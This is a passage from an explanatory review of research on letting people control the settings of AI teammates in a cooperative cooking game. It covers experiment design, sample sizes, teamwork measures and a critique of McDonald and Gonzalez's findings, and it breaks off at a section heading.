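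Random assignment doesn't prevent this because, as *Post-Treatment Confounding in Causal Mediation Studies* (2021) points out, it applies only to the treatment, not to the intermediate result. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that such a comparison generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves the intermediate result unchanged. The mistake is common. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in leading political science journals adjusted for, or selected on, something the treatment could have affected. They show that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction.

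McDonald and Gonzalez had each participant play under every condition, and their model allowed for some people giving higher ratings in general. This should account for some of the differences in skill, but not for rounds in which a person was unusually alert or lucky. The model also adjusted for the partner's settings, but people in the controllable condition had chosen those settings themselves, so the same objection applies to this adjustment.

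The safest course is to report the unadjusted difference in ratings first. Adjusting for skill is fine if the experimenter measures it before assigning conditions, for example in a solo round. To learn how much ratings depend on soup, the experimenter could also vary the cooking time at random, which changes the score without changing anyone's control. (Waiting by a slow pot may be annoying in itself, so this isn't perfect either.)

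Dropping participants can cause the same bias. McDonald and Gonzalez excluded people from the *CoGrid* study who were inactive for at least 97.5% of an episode, or away from the page for 90% of one. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but in an experiment on control, a capable autonomous partner might lead people to stop playing, and excluding them would remove part of the result. The same goes for excluding people who never touched the menu or who saw through the sham. It is better to screen people during the tutorial, before assigning them to a condition.

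### How many people

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting and on how much scores vary. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ* / *δ*)²

where *δ* is the gap between the groups' true averages and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

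In the office task, teams averaged 220 points with a robot that adjusted its own autonomy to the situation and 206 with a robot with no autonomy, with standard deviations of about 35. For a gap of 14 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 6.25 = 98, or roughly 100 people per condition. Salikutluk and colleagues had five conditions, which make ten possible pairs, and they corrected for ten tests. This correction raises the number to about 170 per condition.

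Each condition had ten people. An experiment of that size has 80% power only for gaps of about 46 points or more, or about 64 after the correction. Even without the correction, it would miss a real gap of 14 points about six times out of seven. A non-significant result is therefore very weak evidence that control makes no difference to the score.

Small samples are normal in this field. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a finding that the median user study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, has 20 participants. The paper's researchers calculated that they needed 37 people in one group and 30 in the other to detect their chosen effect size, and they recruited 50 for each.

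The same calculation applies to effects on ratings. If satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting the 1-point placebo effect from the earlier feed study takes about 35 people per condition. Detecting the 0.13-point effect that Hsu and colleagues estimated takes about 2,100 per condition.

Extra rounds can't simply replace extra people. Each office participant played three trials, which gave 30 trials per condition, but a good player tends to score well in all three. If the correlation between two trials by the same person is *ρ* and each person plays *m* trials, the trials carry as much information about the group's average as

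(number of trials) / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30 trials count as 15. With a correlation of 1 they would count as ten, because the second and third trials would add nothing. An analysis that treats all 30 as independent will report too much certainty.

Correlation between a person's scores in two conditions helps a within-person design, because comparing each person with themselves cancels out what the scores share. At a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 14-point gap takes about 50 people in total, rather than about 200 across two separate groups.

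The analysis has to account for which ratings came from the same person. McDonald and Gonzalez had 2,083 ratings from 116 people, about 18 each. Their model included a random intercept, which lets some people rate everything higher than others do. It had no random slope, which would let the effect of control vary from person to person. If some people value control and others are indifferent to it, leaving out the slope makes the average effect look more certain than it is.

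### A model design

The design below tests settings in Cramped Room, where one person can make a soup alone but dividing the work still helps. Each participant plays under only one condition because the design includes a sham condition.

| Condition | What the person sees before each round | The AI's settings | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Working menu | The person's choice | With neutral: is offering control worthwhile? |
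| Yoked, visible | Another person's settings | That person's choice | With controllable: does it help to choose for yourself? |
| Yoked, hidden | No settings | Another person's choice | With yoked, visible: does it help to know the settings? |
| Neutral | No settings | All neutral | With sham: does believing you have control help? |
| Sham | Menu that does nothing | All neutral | With neutral, as above |

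1. Run a pilot to check that the neutral partner plays well, that each setting changes the AI's behaviour, and how much scores vary. The 35 points above belong to the office task and won't carry over to soups.
2. Give everyone the tutorial and then a solo round. Screen out people who can't finish a soup, and keep the solo score as the measure of skill.
3. Assign people at random in blocks of ten, two per condition. Before the first block, run about 20 extra people in the controllable condition to supply settings for the first yoked participants, and leave their results out of the analysis. After that, use each controllable participant's choices, round by round, for one person in each yoked condition.
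4. Allow the same 20-second pause before every round, with the clock stopped. People without a menu choose the colour of the AI's hat.
5. Play two practice rounds and six scored rounds of three minutes each, with the same bonus per soup in every condition. Collect ratings after each scored round, and record every onion, plating and delivery by either cook.
6. Average each person's six scores, and make the four comparisons in the table, adjusting only for the solo score. Do the same for the ratings, without adjusting for the team's score. Commit to these analyses publicly before collecting data.
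7. Ask people at the end whether they thought the controls worked, but keep the doubters in the main analysis. Then tell the sham group the truth.

If the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.4 standard deviations, as in the office example, this design needs about 140 people per condition, or 700 in all, after correcting for four comparisons. That is far more than most studies of AI teammates recruit, but slightly fewer than the 762 in Hsu and colleagues' experiment. A laboratory that can't recruit that many could drop the hidden and sham conditions and compare controllable only with neutral and yoked, which takes about 360 people in all. The smaller design can still test whether having control is better than leaving a good partner alone. But if choosing for yourself does help, researchers won't be able to tell how much of the benefit comes from merely believing that you are in charge.

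## Measuring perceived and actual teamwork

An experiment like the one just described produces ratings and a log of every onion, plating and delivery. Researchers can derive several measures of teamwork from either, but some could be misleading when testing the effects of human control.

### Asking people about their partner

The quickest measure is a single statement that people agree or disagree with, such as McDonald and Gonzalez's statement that the partner was effective. *Effect of Human Involvement on Work Performance and Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), a study of recycling with a robot, used "I felt comfortable working with the robot". People can rate a statement like this in seconds, so they can rate it after every round. But someone who calls the AI's cook effective might mean that it was fast, that it followed its settings or that it kept out of the way, and we can't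 tell which from the rating alone.

Combining several statements gives a broader measure. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play the card game Hanabi with two of eight AI partners. After four games with a partner, people rated whether they trusted it, understood its intentions and found it predictable, among other things. The researchers added six of the answers together to get a teamwork rating. The team's score correlated with this rating at only 0.35, so it accounts for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Without a partner that moved at random, the correlation was 0.20, which accounts for about 4%.

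People reacted to visible mistakes. They could click a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable. When they clicked it after an AI played a card, 43% of the time the AI should have known the card was unplayable. The Any-Play partner made this mistake relatively often and got low ratings, even though it was one of the two best at playing with other AI programs.

Researchers who study robots often ask people about collaborative fluency, which *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) defined as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities" in a well-synchronised team. People typically rate whether they and the robot worked fluently together and whether it acted at the right time. These questions suit a kitchen where cooks collide or wait for each other. However, an expert review in the HRI Scale Database (*Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 2024) found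 that Hoffman reported the scale's reliability and a validity test, but no test of whether its statements measure one thing or several.

Fluency ratings may also be insensitive to timing. For *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, researchers showed people videos in which they had varied when the human and the robot acted, and most of the fluency ratings didn't differ. (Watching a robot keep someone waiting is less annoying than waiting yourself, so people who had taken part might have noticed more.)

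Workload questionnaires measure how demanding people found the teamwork. In the best-known one, NASA-TLX, people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and success. Researchers often combine the six ratings into one number, which can hide the effects of giving people control. For example, choosing settings might increase mental demand but reduce frustration, leaving the total unchanged. A low total doesn't necessarily mean the teamwork was good, because a person whose partner does all the cooking has little to do.

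Researchers can also offer people another round and let them choose whether to play it with the same partner. This choice affects what happens to them next, so it is less likely than a rating to reflect only politeness. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) used this method with a coin-collecting game. People's ratings of the partner's warmth and competence predicted their choice better than their own score did (0.24 versus 0.10 on a measure of fit from 0 to 1). Perceived warmth mattered most, and perceived competence was not significantly related to the choice.

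The players' interests partly conflicted in that game, and some people described taking coins from partners that were too nice. Warmth may matter less in a kitchen where both cooks share the score. We also can't tell from someone's choice of partner why they made it. They might pick a controllable partner because it makes more soup, because they like being in charge, or because they haven't tried all the settings yet.

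### Two new scales

In April 2026, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, introduced two questionnaires for people who work with AI.

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how cooperative a partner seemed during one stretch of work. It draws on the same theory as Klein and colleagues' argument that teammates must be predictable and directable. People rate 15 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). The statements are based on eight qualities of a good partner: it makes its intentions visible, lets others follow its progress, communicates well, knows its limits, is reliable, takes direction, focuses on what matters and coordinates with others.

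The Teaming Perception Scale measures the feeling of being a team, which may take several rounds to develop. It is based on the idea from evolutionary theory that cooperating means giving something up so that someone else benefits. People therefore rate their own contribution as well as their partner's. The scale has three statements about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three about the person ("I supported the agent") and three about the partner ("The agent supported me").

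Attig and colleagues tested the scales in three studies with 409 people:

- 94 students played Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based program derived from human play, and with a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.
- 182 online participants corrected encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot, one of which didn't help with factual errors at all.
- 133 drivers of electric cars rated Tesla's trip planner, using only the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, because a route planner doesn't do enough on its own to feel like a teammate.

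The researchers checked whether people's answers to different statements rose and fell together, as they should if the statements measure the same thing. They dropped one cooperativity statement that fitted poorly. The other 14 were highly consistent, with an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 out of 1. However, the assumption that they measure a single thing fitted the data badly for one version of the chatbot. Cooperativity ratings also correlated with related ratings, most strongly with the partner's perceived competence (0.74 on average).

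The Hanabi study gives the best evidence on whether the scales distinguish good partners from bad ones. The learned program was expected to be the bad partner because it had trained with only one other program.

| Average rating, 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based program | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming Perception, all statements | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
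| – about the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| – about the partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| – about oneself | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Ratings of the two programs differed by more than one standard deviation on both scales. The gap between the rule-based program and a human partner was small on Perceived Cooperativity (0.23 standard deviations) and not significant on Teaming Perception. The researchers told participants whether their partner was human before they gave their ratings, so even the small gap may partly reflect what participants think of AI in general.

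A test of control is likely to involve small differences in ratings, since the controllable and neutral partners can be the same network with different settings. Detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 150 people, each of whom rates both partners.

When rating statements about themselves, people said they had contributed equally well with all three partners, and their answers to the three statements weren't very consistent with each other. Including these statements shrinks the gap between the two programs from about 1.5 points to 1. Attig and colleagues recommend reporting the three parts separately.

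The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has another problem in a test of control. Two of its 14 statements are about whether the partner could react to guidance and whether the person could influence how it proceeded. A working settings menu should raise both ratings almost by definition. If it raised each by two points and changed nothing else, the overall average would rise by about 0.3 points, which an experimenter might mistake for better teamwork. Treating those two statements as a measure of felt control and averaging the other 12 would be safer. Some of those 12, such as one about whether the partner kept the person informed, make little sense for a cook that can't talk, so experimenters should check in a pilot which ones people feel able to rate.

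Neither scale is a substitute for measuring what the team did. Attig and colleagues have not yet tested whether the ratings predict performance.

### What the score leaves out

A fast AI can earn the team a high score while the person contributes little. Who does what can also change while the score stays about the same. In the CoGrid demonstration, McDonald and Gonzalez found that the 23 people made a growing share of the deliveries over the 20 rounds with the AI partner, while scores stayed about level. The participants seemed to prefer serving to filling pots.

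These people had no settings to adjust, so they changed the division of labour by playing differently. An experimenter who gives people a "Delivering Dishes" setting and then sees them deliver more therefore needs a comparison group, because some of that change might have happened without the setting. Delivery is also only one of about five tasks in each soup. Someone who takes over the serving and stops fetching onions may have swapped jobs without doing more work, so it is better to count every task.

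An experimenter can estimate what the person adds by pairing the AI's cook with a partner that stands still, then subtracting that pair's score from the human-AI team's score. For example, if the AI makes six soups alone and seven with a person, the person has added one. The difference could be negative if the person mostly gets in the way. This method doesn't work in Forced Coordination, where the AI scores nothing alone, so the person would get credit for every soup.

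*MAD-TN* (2019) lists four timing measures of fluency that don't require a questionnaire: how long the person is idle, how long the robot is idle, how long both are active at once, and "functional delay". *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) measured functional delay as the time between the person finishing an action and the robot starting its next one, and cites Hoffman for strong correlations between such measures and how fluent the work feels. These measures probably suit a robot at a packing table better than a cook in a kitchen, because a cook that keeps moving without doing anything useful would not count as idle.

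### Counting how the cooks rely on each other

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured actual teamwork by counting the times one cook made use of something the other had done. They used STRIPS, a notation from automated planning that describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and its effects. The measure works as follows:

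1. Record a game and translate each moment into simple facts, such as "there is an onion on the counter".
2. List the preconditions and effects of each action. "Onion on the counter" is an effect of putting an onion there and a precondition of picking it up.
3. Find each pair of actions in which one cook's effect meets the other cook's later precondition. In symbols, add(*a*ⱼ) ⊆ pre(*a*ᵢ), where *a*ⱼ is the giver's action, *a*ᵢ is the receiver's later action, "add" means the facts that an action makes true, and "pre" means its preconditions.
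4. Follow the object that links the two actions, and keep the pair only if the object ends up in a delivered soup.
5. Discard the pair if the object went round in a loop, either because the giver got it back unchanged or because the receiver had already held it in the same state.
6. Count the remaining pairs. The researchers call these constructive interdependencies.

The count goes up by one if a person puts an onion on the counter and the AI's cook adds it to a soup that someone delivers, but not if the person picks the onion up again. The researchers also counted the actions that could have started a handover and how often the other cook failed to follow up.

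Thirty-six students took part, five of them in a pilot, and each played 16 rounds with different AI partners. These partners came from four training methods: Fictitious Co-Play, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, COLE and MEP. COLE and MEP also train a cook with a varied pool of partners. The rounds took place in Forced Coordination and in Counter Circuit, where passing onions across the counter is efficient but optional.

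The table gives the averages for Counter Circuit. Handovers per soup are calculated from the other columns, assuming the usual 20 points per soup.

| AI partner | Score | Constructive handovers per round | Handovers per soup | Human attempts the partner ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 70% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 82% |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play | 41 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 81% |
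| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 98% |

A team that passed every onion across the counter would make three handovers per soup, but none of these teams averaged even one. COLE had the best score and the most handovers per round, but the lowest-scoring partner had the most handovers per soup. Across rounds, score and constructive interdependence correlated at only 0.19. When each AI was paired with a copy of itself, the COLE pair and the Hidden-Utility Self-Play pair both scored 120 in Counter Circuit, but the COLE pair made about ten constructive handovers and the other pair made about two.

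The correlation of 0.81 in Forced Coordination is less informative than it looks, because the measure mostly repeats the score in that kitchen. Each soup requires three onions and a dish to cross the counter, so every 20 points should involve four handovers. The average handover counts are very close to a fifth of the average scores.

People didn't seem to notice how little their partners cooperated. In Counter Circuit, they rated the statement "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" 3.33 out of 5 on average, significantly above the neutral 3. This conflicts with the behavioural data less than it seems to, because those data count any action that could start a handover as an "attempt", even putting an onion down just to free one's hands. Even in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, the partners ignored 37–41% of attempts. The significance test also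 treated 169 ratings as independent, though they came from a few dozen people at most.

The measure leaves out good teamwork that involves no handovers. Two cooks who each run their own pot and stay out of each other's way would have a count of zero. More handovers also don't always lead to a better score. When Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for constructive handovers to the training reward, the AI cooks made more of them but scored about the same. In a test of control, the count is best used to describe how a team got its score, not as a second score to maximise.

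### The price of control

People don't always choose the settings that score best, as the next section describes. An experimenter could report what this costs as a price of control:

price of control = score under the best available setting − score under the settings people chose

For the first score, the experimenter assigns each person a setting at random and shows them which one they have. The second score comes from people who choose their own setting in the same kitchen.

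In a hypothetical example, people average 9.0 soups per round when assigned a partner that fills pots, 8.0 with a neutral partner, and 7.5 with a partner that serves. When people choose for themselves, 50% pick the pot-filler, 30% pick the neutral partner and 20% pick the server, and they average 8.7 soups. Letting people choose therefore yields 9.0 − 8.7 = 0.3 fewer soups per round than assigning everyone the pot-filler.

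Control still helps in this example, since people who choose a setting make 0.7 more soups than people with the neutral partner, the one they would have had without a menu. A positive price means only that people would have made even more soups if everyone had been given the best setting.

The example also separates what people chose from how well they played with it. If choosers did exactly as well as people assigned to the same settings, they would average 0.5 × 9.0 + 0.3 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 8.4 soups, which is 0.6 fewer than the best setting's average. In the example they average 8.7, perhaps because the settings suited them or because they tried harder with a partner they had set up. If this gain of 0.3 soups were larger than 0.6, letting people choose would produce more soups than any single setting.

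The main statistical risk is that the best setting in the data may have scored highest partly by luck. If nine settings were equally good and each average had a standard error of half a soup, the highest would look about 0.7 soups better than it was, on average. Human control would then appear to lower the score even if it didn't. To avoid this, the experimenter can use half the data to pick the best setting and the other half to estimate its score.

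### Reading ratings and scores together

The table assumes that the experimenter randomly assigned people to a controllable partner or a good neutral one.

| Ratings with control | Score with control | What this justifies saying | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Level | People prefer having control, and it costs the team little or nothing. | Whether they like choosing, or like knowing what the partner will do |
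| Up | Up | Control helps the team, and people prefer it. | How much of the preference comes from the extra soup |
| Up | Down | People prefer having control even though the team does worse. | Whether the preference is worth the loss, which depends on what the score stands for |

The experimenter should decide beforehand how big a loss would matter, perhaps half a soup per round, and call the score "level" only if the confidence interval rules out a loss of that size. A difference that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a small study can easily miss a large loss. If the interval is too wide, the result supports a claim about what people prefer but not about what control does to the score.

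## What happened when people set their partner's behaviour

In McDonald and Gonzalez's second experiment, people rated an AI partner as more effective and more enjoyable when they could choose its settings, and they mostly picked that partner when offered a choice of partners. The experiment gives much less evidence about actual teamwork, because McDonald and Gonzalez did not compare the scores of teams with and without control over the AI's settings.

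### Three versions of one partner

The researchers recruited 116 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each of them a base amount plus a bonus for every dish the team delivered. After tutorials on the game, on playing with an AI and on using the settings, each person played in two of the five kitchens. The same trained network ran the AI's cook throughout, but people met it in three versions:

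- **Controllable:** Before each round, the person set "Delivering Dishes" and "Onions in Pot" to Encourage, Neutral or Discourage.
- **Fixed:** The partner had randomly drawn settings, which the person could see but not change. They stayed the same from round to round.
- **Hidden:** The partner again had randomly drawn settings that stayed the same, but the person couldn't see them and knew only that the partner's behaviour was unspecified.

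In each kitchen, people played three rounds with each version and then a tenth round with whichever they wanted. After a round, they used a slider from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree" to rate whether the partner was enjoyable to work with, predictable, and an effective teammate. People who could see the settings also rated whether the partner had followed those settings. McDonald and Gonzalez divided each slider into 21 steps for the analysis.

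The researchers predicted that people would prefer the controllable partner to the fixed one at the same level of performance, that this preference would weaken when the controllable partner strayed from its settings, and that people would use the settings to make their partner more predictable.

### How people rated the partners

The table gives the results of a regression, which estimates how much a rating changes with one factor while the others stay the same. Besides the factors shown, the regression adjusts for the kitchen, the partner's settings and the tendency of some people to give higher ratings. The estimates are in steps on the 21-step scale, with standard errors in brackets. As a rule of thumb, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error.

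| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rather than hidden partner | 1.76 (0.25) | 0.39 (0.24) | 0.18 (0.23) |
| Controllable rather than hidden partner | 2.09 (0.27) | 1.55 (0.25) | 1.39 (0.25) |
| One more point of team score | 0.90 (0.05) | 1.25 (0.05) | 1.23 (0.04) |

Most of the gain in predictability came from seeing the settings. People rated the fixed partner 1.76 steps more predictable than the hidden one, and choosing the settings added only another 0.33. This isn't surprising, since knowing that the cook will avoid the plates is equally informative whoever chose that setting.

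Effectiveness and enjoyment show the opposite pattern. Seeing the settings raised these ratings by 0.39 and 0.18 steps, neither of which is statistically significant. Choosing the settings brought the gains to 1.55 and 1.39. So knowing what the partner was supposed to do didn't by itself make people like it much better. Seeing the settings may still have a small benefit, because the 95% confidence interval for effectiveness runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. It might also have helped some people and annoyed others, who could see what was wrong with their partner but couldn't change it.

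The gain of 1.55 steps in rated effectiveness is about 8% of the scale. If one point of score is one dish, as in McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment, each extra dish goes with an effectiveness rating 1.25 steps higher. On that assumption, the gain from having control matches the difference for about 1.2 extra dishes per round (1.55 ÷ 1.25). For enjoyment, the equivalent is about 1.1 extra dishes.

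Participants never had to choose between an extra dish and control, so this doesn't mean they would give up a dish to have control. The comparison is also rougher than it looks, because each extra dish goes with a 0.90-step rise even in predictability ratings, though serving soup doesn't make a cook easier to predict. Perhaps predictable partners help teams score, or people in a good mood after a good round rate everything higher.

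### When the partner ignores its settings

McDonald and Gonzalez ran another regression on the rounds with visible settings, adding people's ratings of how well the partner had followed those settings. This regression directly compares the controllable partner with the fixed one.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable rather than fixed partner, at average obedience | 0.01 (0.20) | 0.94 (0.22) | 0.83 (0.21) |
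| One more point of team score | 0.23 (0.03) | 0.64 (0.03) | 0.63 (0.03) |
| One step higher on "followed its settings" | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.55 (0.03) | 0.57 (0.03) |
| Extra effect of that step if the partner is controllable | −0.02 (0.04) | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.16 (0.04) |

The last row is an interaction, so the effect of obedience depends on which partner the person has. If the fixed partner seems one step less obedient, its effectiveness rating falls by 0.55. For the controllable partner, the rating falls by 0.55 + 0.18 = 0.73, about a third more.

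The controllable partner's advantage in effectiveness is therefore

0.94 + 0.18 × *F*

where *F* is how many steps above or below average the person rated its obedience. At average obedience the advantage is 0.94 steps, and at five steps above average it is 1.84. At five steps below average it has almost gone (0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04), and beyond that the formula predicts that people will prefer the partner they couldn't control. The enjoyment ratings give nearly the same break-even point, since 0.83 ÷ 0.16 is also about 5.2. It is only an estimate, though. The uncertainty in the 0.18 alone would put the break-even point for effectiveness anywhere from about four to nine steps below average.

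McDonald and Gonzalez conclude that a partner's deviations from its settings do more harm when the person specified those settings. That is plausible, but people may also just pay more attention to settings they chose. Someone whose partner has arbitrary settings has little reason to check whether it follows them.

People rated obedience on the same questionnaire as everything else, so someone who disliked the partner might mark it down on all four statements. That would make obedience look more important than it is. Measuring obedience by counting what the AI's cook did would avoid this.

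When designers give users a settings menu, users expect the AI to follow their settings. If the AI fetches a plate despite "Discourage", users may see it as disobedient even when it is cooking well.

### The partner people chose

McDonald and Gonzalez report a statistical model's predictions of which partner people would choose for the tenth round, adjusted for the kitchen, the settings and the scores people had achieved with each partner. In every kitchen, it predicts that most people will choose the controllable partner.

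This choice is better evidence than a rating in one respect, because it determined whom people played with next. But it doesn't show that they valued control for its own sake. People could give the controllable partner any of the nine combinations of settings, including the fixed partner's. Someone who cared only about the bonus, and had got on well with the fixed partner, could choose the controllable one and copy those settings with a few clicks. They could also try other settings that might work better.

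An experimenter could separate these motives by letting people choose between a controllable partner and a good fixed partner, with a slightly higher bonus per dish for choosing the fixed one. The extra bonus needed for half of them to choose the fixed partner would measure how much they value control.

### The settings people chose

McDonald and Gonzalez then looked at the settings people picked for the last round and the average score under each combination. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other combinations scored as well or better. In Counter Circuit, they split between two combinations that scored below the best available. One encouraged onions and discouraged delivering, and the other encouraged both. In Forced Coordination, where the AI's cook has to do all the cooking and serving, the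 vast majority encouraged both.

The researchers read this as some indication that people value predictability over the score. They reason that a partner with opposite settings favours one job, so its actions are easier to predict. Its behaviour has lower entropy, a measure of how evenly its actions are spread over the possibilities. A cook that divides its actions equally between two jobs has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that does the same job nine times out of ten has about 0.5 bits.

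The argument's link between entropy and predictability is weak. A cook that fills the pots whenever there is room and serves whenever a soup is ready does both jobs, so its entropy is high, but anyone who can see the pots knows what it will do next. It also isn't clear that people like low entropy. In Hanabi, Siu and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to AI partners whose actions varied more, when the analysis excluded the partner that moved at random. McDonald and Gonzalez could check the link between entropy and predictability in their own data by comparing the predictability ratings of partners with opposite settings and partners with matching ones, but they don't report this comparison.

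A simpler explanation is that people didn't know which settings scored best. Each person had three rounds with the controllable partner in each kitchen, so they could try at most three of the nine combinations. They might have seen a fourth with the fixed partner. With one round of each, they would have had trouble telling a good combination from a lucky round, so they probably chose what seemed sensible.

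The idea that people chose the settings that seemed sensible fits the choices in all five kitchens fairly well. It makes sense to tell the AI to do one job and leave the other to the person when two cooks can divide the work, and to encourage every task when the AI has to do everything. The predictability explanation fits only three of the five kitchens, and McDonald and Gonzalez acknowledge that the other two don't directly support their prediction. Counter Circuit is an awkward case for both explanations because its best strategy isn't obvious.

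People may also have preferred one of the jobs. In the researchers' *CoGrid* demonstration, people who could not adjust their partner gradually took over more of the deliveries. People who preferred delivering would have the AI fill the pots, as it did in one of the two popular combinations in Counter Circuit. Someone who wanted only predictability would have no reason to prefer that combination to its reverse.

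The claim that better settings were available also calls for caution, because some of the averages come from so few people that the top-scoring combination may owe part of its lead to luck. The 116 people played in two kitchens each, with about 46 people in each kitchen. If the random draws were even, about six of them had a given combination as a fixed partner and another six had it as a hidden one. The rest of the data for that combination came from people who chose it, and they may have been better or worse players than average.

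An experimenter could test whether people trade score for predictability by showing them a reliable average score for every combination before the last round. People who still chose a lower-scoring combination would be giving up points for something else, and the experimenter could ask them what it was.

### What happened to the score

McDonald and Gonzalez report scores by kitchen and by combination of settings, but not by whether the partner was controllable, fixed or hidden. They write that people preferred controllable partners "keeping objective performance constant", which means that the regression adjusted for score, not that the teams performed equally well. The published regression results are consistent with control raising the score, lowering it or leaving it unchanged.

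Because control may affect the score, the adjustment could also have made the 1.55-step gain in effectiveness too large or too small. The average score and rating for each of the three partners would resolve most of this uncertainty, and the researchers must already have them.

Even if teams scored higher with control, the result wouldn't show that people should control a capable AI. The hidden partner wasn't free to choose its own approach, even though nobody told it what to do. It had random settings that it couldn't change, and some of them penalised it for doing work the team needed. Only one of the eight possible combinations was neutral on both jobs, leaving the AI to pursue only the team's score. If all eight were equally likely, about 15 of the 116 people had a hidden partner like that.

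The regression adjusts for the settings, so bad random settings probably don't explain the whole gap in ratings. But people were comparing setting the partner's behaviour themselves with having it set at random, and they might not prefer control to a partner that makes good decisions.

### Why choosing might raise the ratings

The simplest explanation is that people chose partners that suited them. Someone who likes serving can choose a cook that fills pots, and someone who hates being crowded can choose one that stays away from the plates. Adjusting for the settings can't remove this benefit, because the same settings suit one person and irritate another. The benefit may not show up in the score either, since a round can produce the usual number of soups with much less jostling.

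Choosing may also lead people to blame themselves when things go wrong, as viewers often did in *The illusion of control*. In the kitchen, someone who told the AI to avoid onions and then ran out of soup might blame their own choice of setting and rate the partner kindly. This fits with people judging partners more harshly when they ignored their settings, because people could then blame the partner instead of themselves.

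Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were interested in. They had a tutorial on the controls and then met three partners, one with a working menu, one with a menu they couldn't use and one with no menu. Some may have rated the controllable partner highly because it clearly stood out, or rated the others lower because they missed having control. McDonald and Gonzalez don't report the order in which participants met the partners, so we can't tell whether practice favoured one of them.

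A pure illusion of control is less likely, because the settings changed what the partner was rewarded for, so people who felt their choices mattered were presumably right. The results of *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* and of Hsu and colleagues also give little reason to expect choice alone to have a large effect.

### Forecasts that people could adjust

Perhaps people want at least a little say in what a machine does. The best evidence for this comes from forecasting. People often refuse to rely on an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether letting people adjust the forecasts would make them more willing to rely on the algorithm.

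In the first study, 288 people estimated how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, from nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They were offered a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, only 32% chose the model. Of those who could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, as did 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

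The second study, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust.

| Adjustment allowed | People who chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles persuaded nearly as many of them to use the model as letting them adjust by up to 10. Two percentiles is very little when the model is typically off by 17.5, and most people didn't use the full adjustment they were allowed. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome rather than more control.

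People were also more likely to use another person's forecasts when they could adjust them by up to 5 percentiles. The share who used them rose from 21% to 41%, compared with a rise from 46% to 69% for the algorithm's forecasts. People's wish for a say may therefore have little to do with AI.

In the third study, people made ten forecasts with a method they hadn't chosen. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than those who had to accept them, and people limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people with no limit. But the adjustments didn't improve the forecasts, and people who could adjust freely made significantly larger errors than people who couldn't adjust.

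Yet control improved accuracy in the first two studies, because people who had it were more willing to use the model instead of their own, usually worse, judgment. Control couldn't have this effect in McDonald and Gonzalez's kitchen, where everyone had to cook with the AI. In a workplace where staff can switch the AI off, letting them adjust its settings might improve performance because they would be less likely to switch it off, even if the settings they chose were slightly worse than the defaults.

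*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) examines whether understanding how a model works could replace the power to adjust it, a question the forecasting studies left open. It concludes that a tangible sense of control may matter more than seeing how the model works. Similarly, in the kitchen study, showing people the settings did little for effectiveness and enjoyment unless they could also change them.

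These forecasting models only gave advice, so the parallel with a shared workspace is loose, but it suggests a test. An experimenter could weaken the kitchen's Encourage and Discourage settings until they barely changed the AI's behaviour. Ratings should stay almost as high as with the full settings if a little control is enough, but fall towards those of a neutral partner if people care about having a partner that suits them.

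### A partner that leaves people something to do

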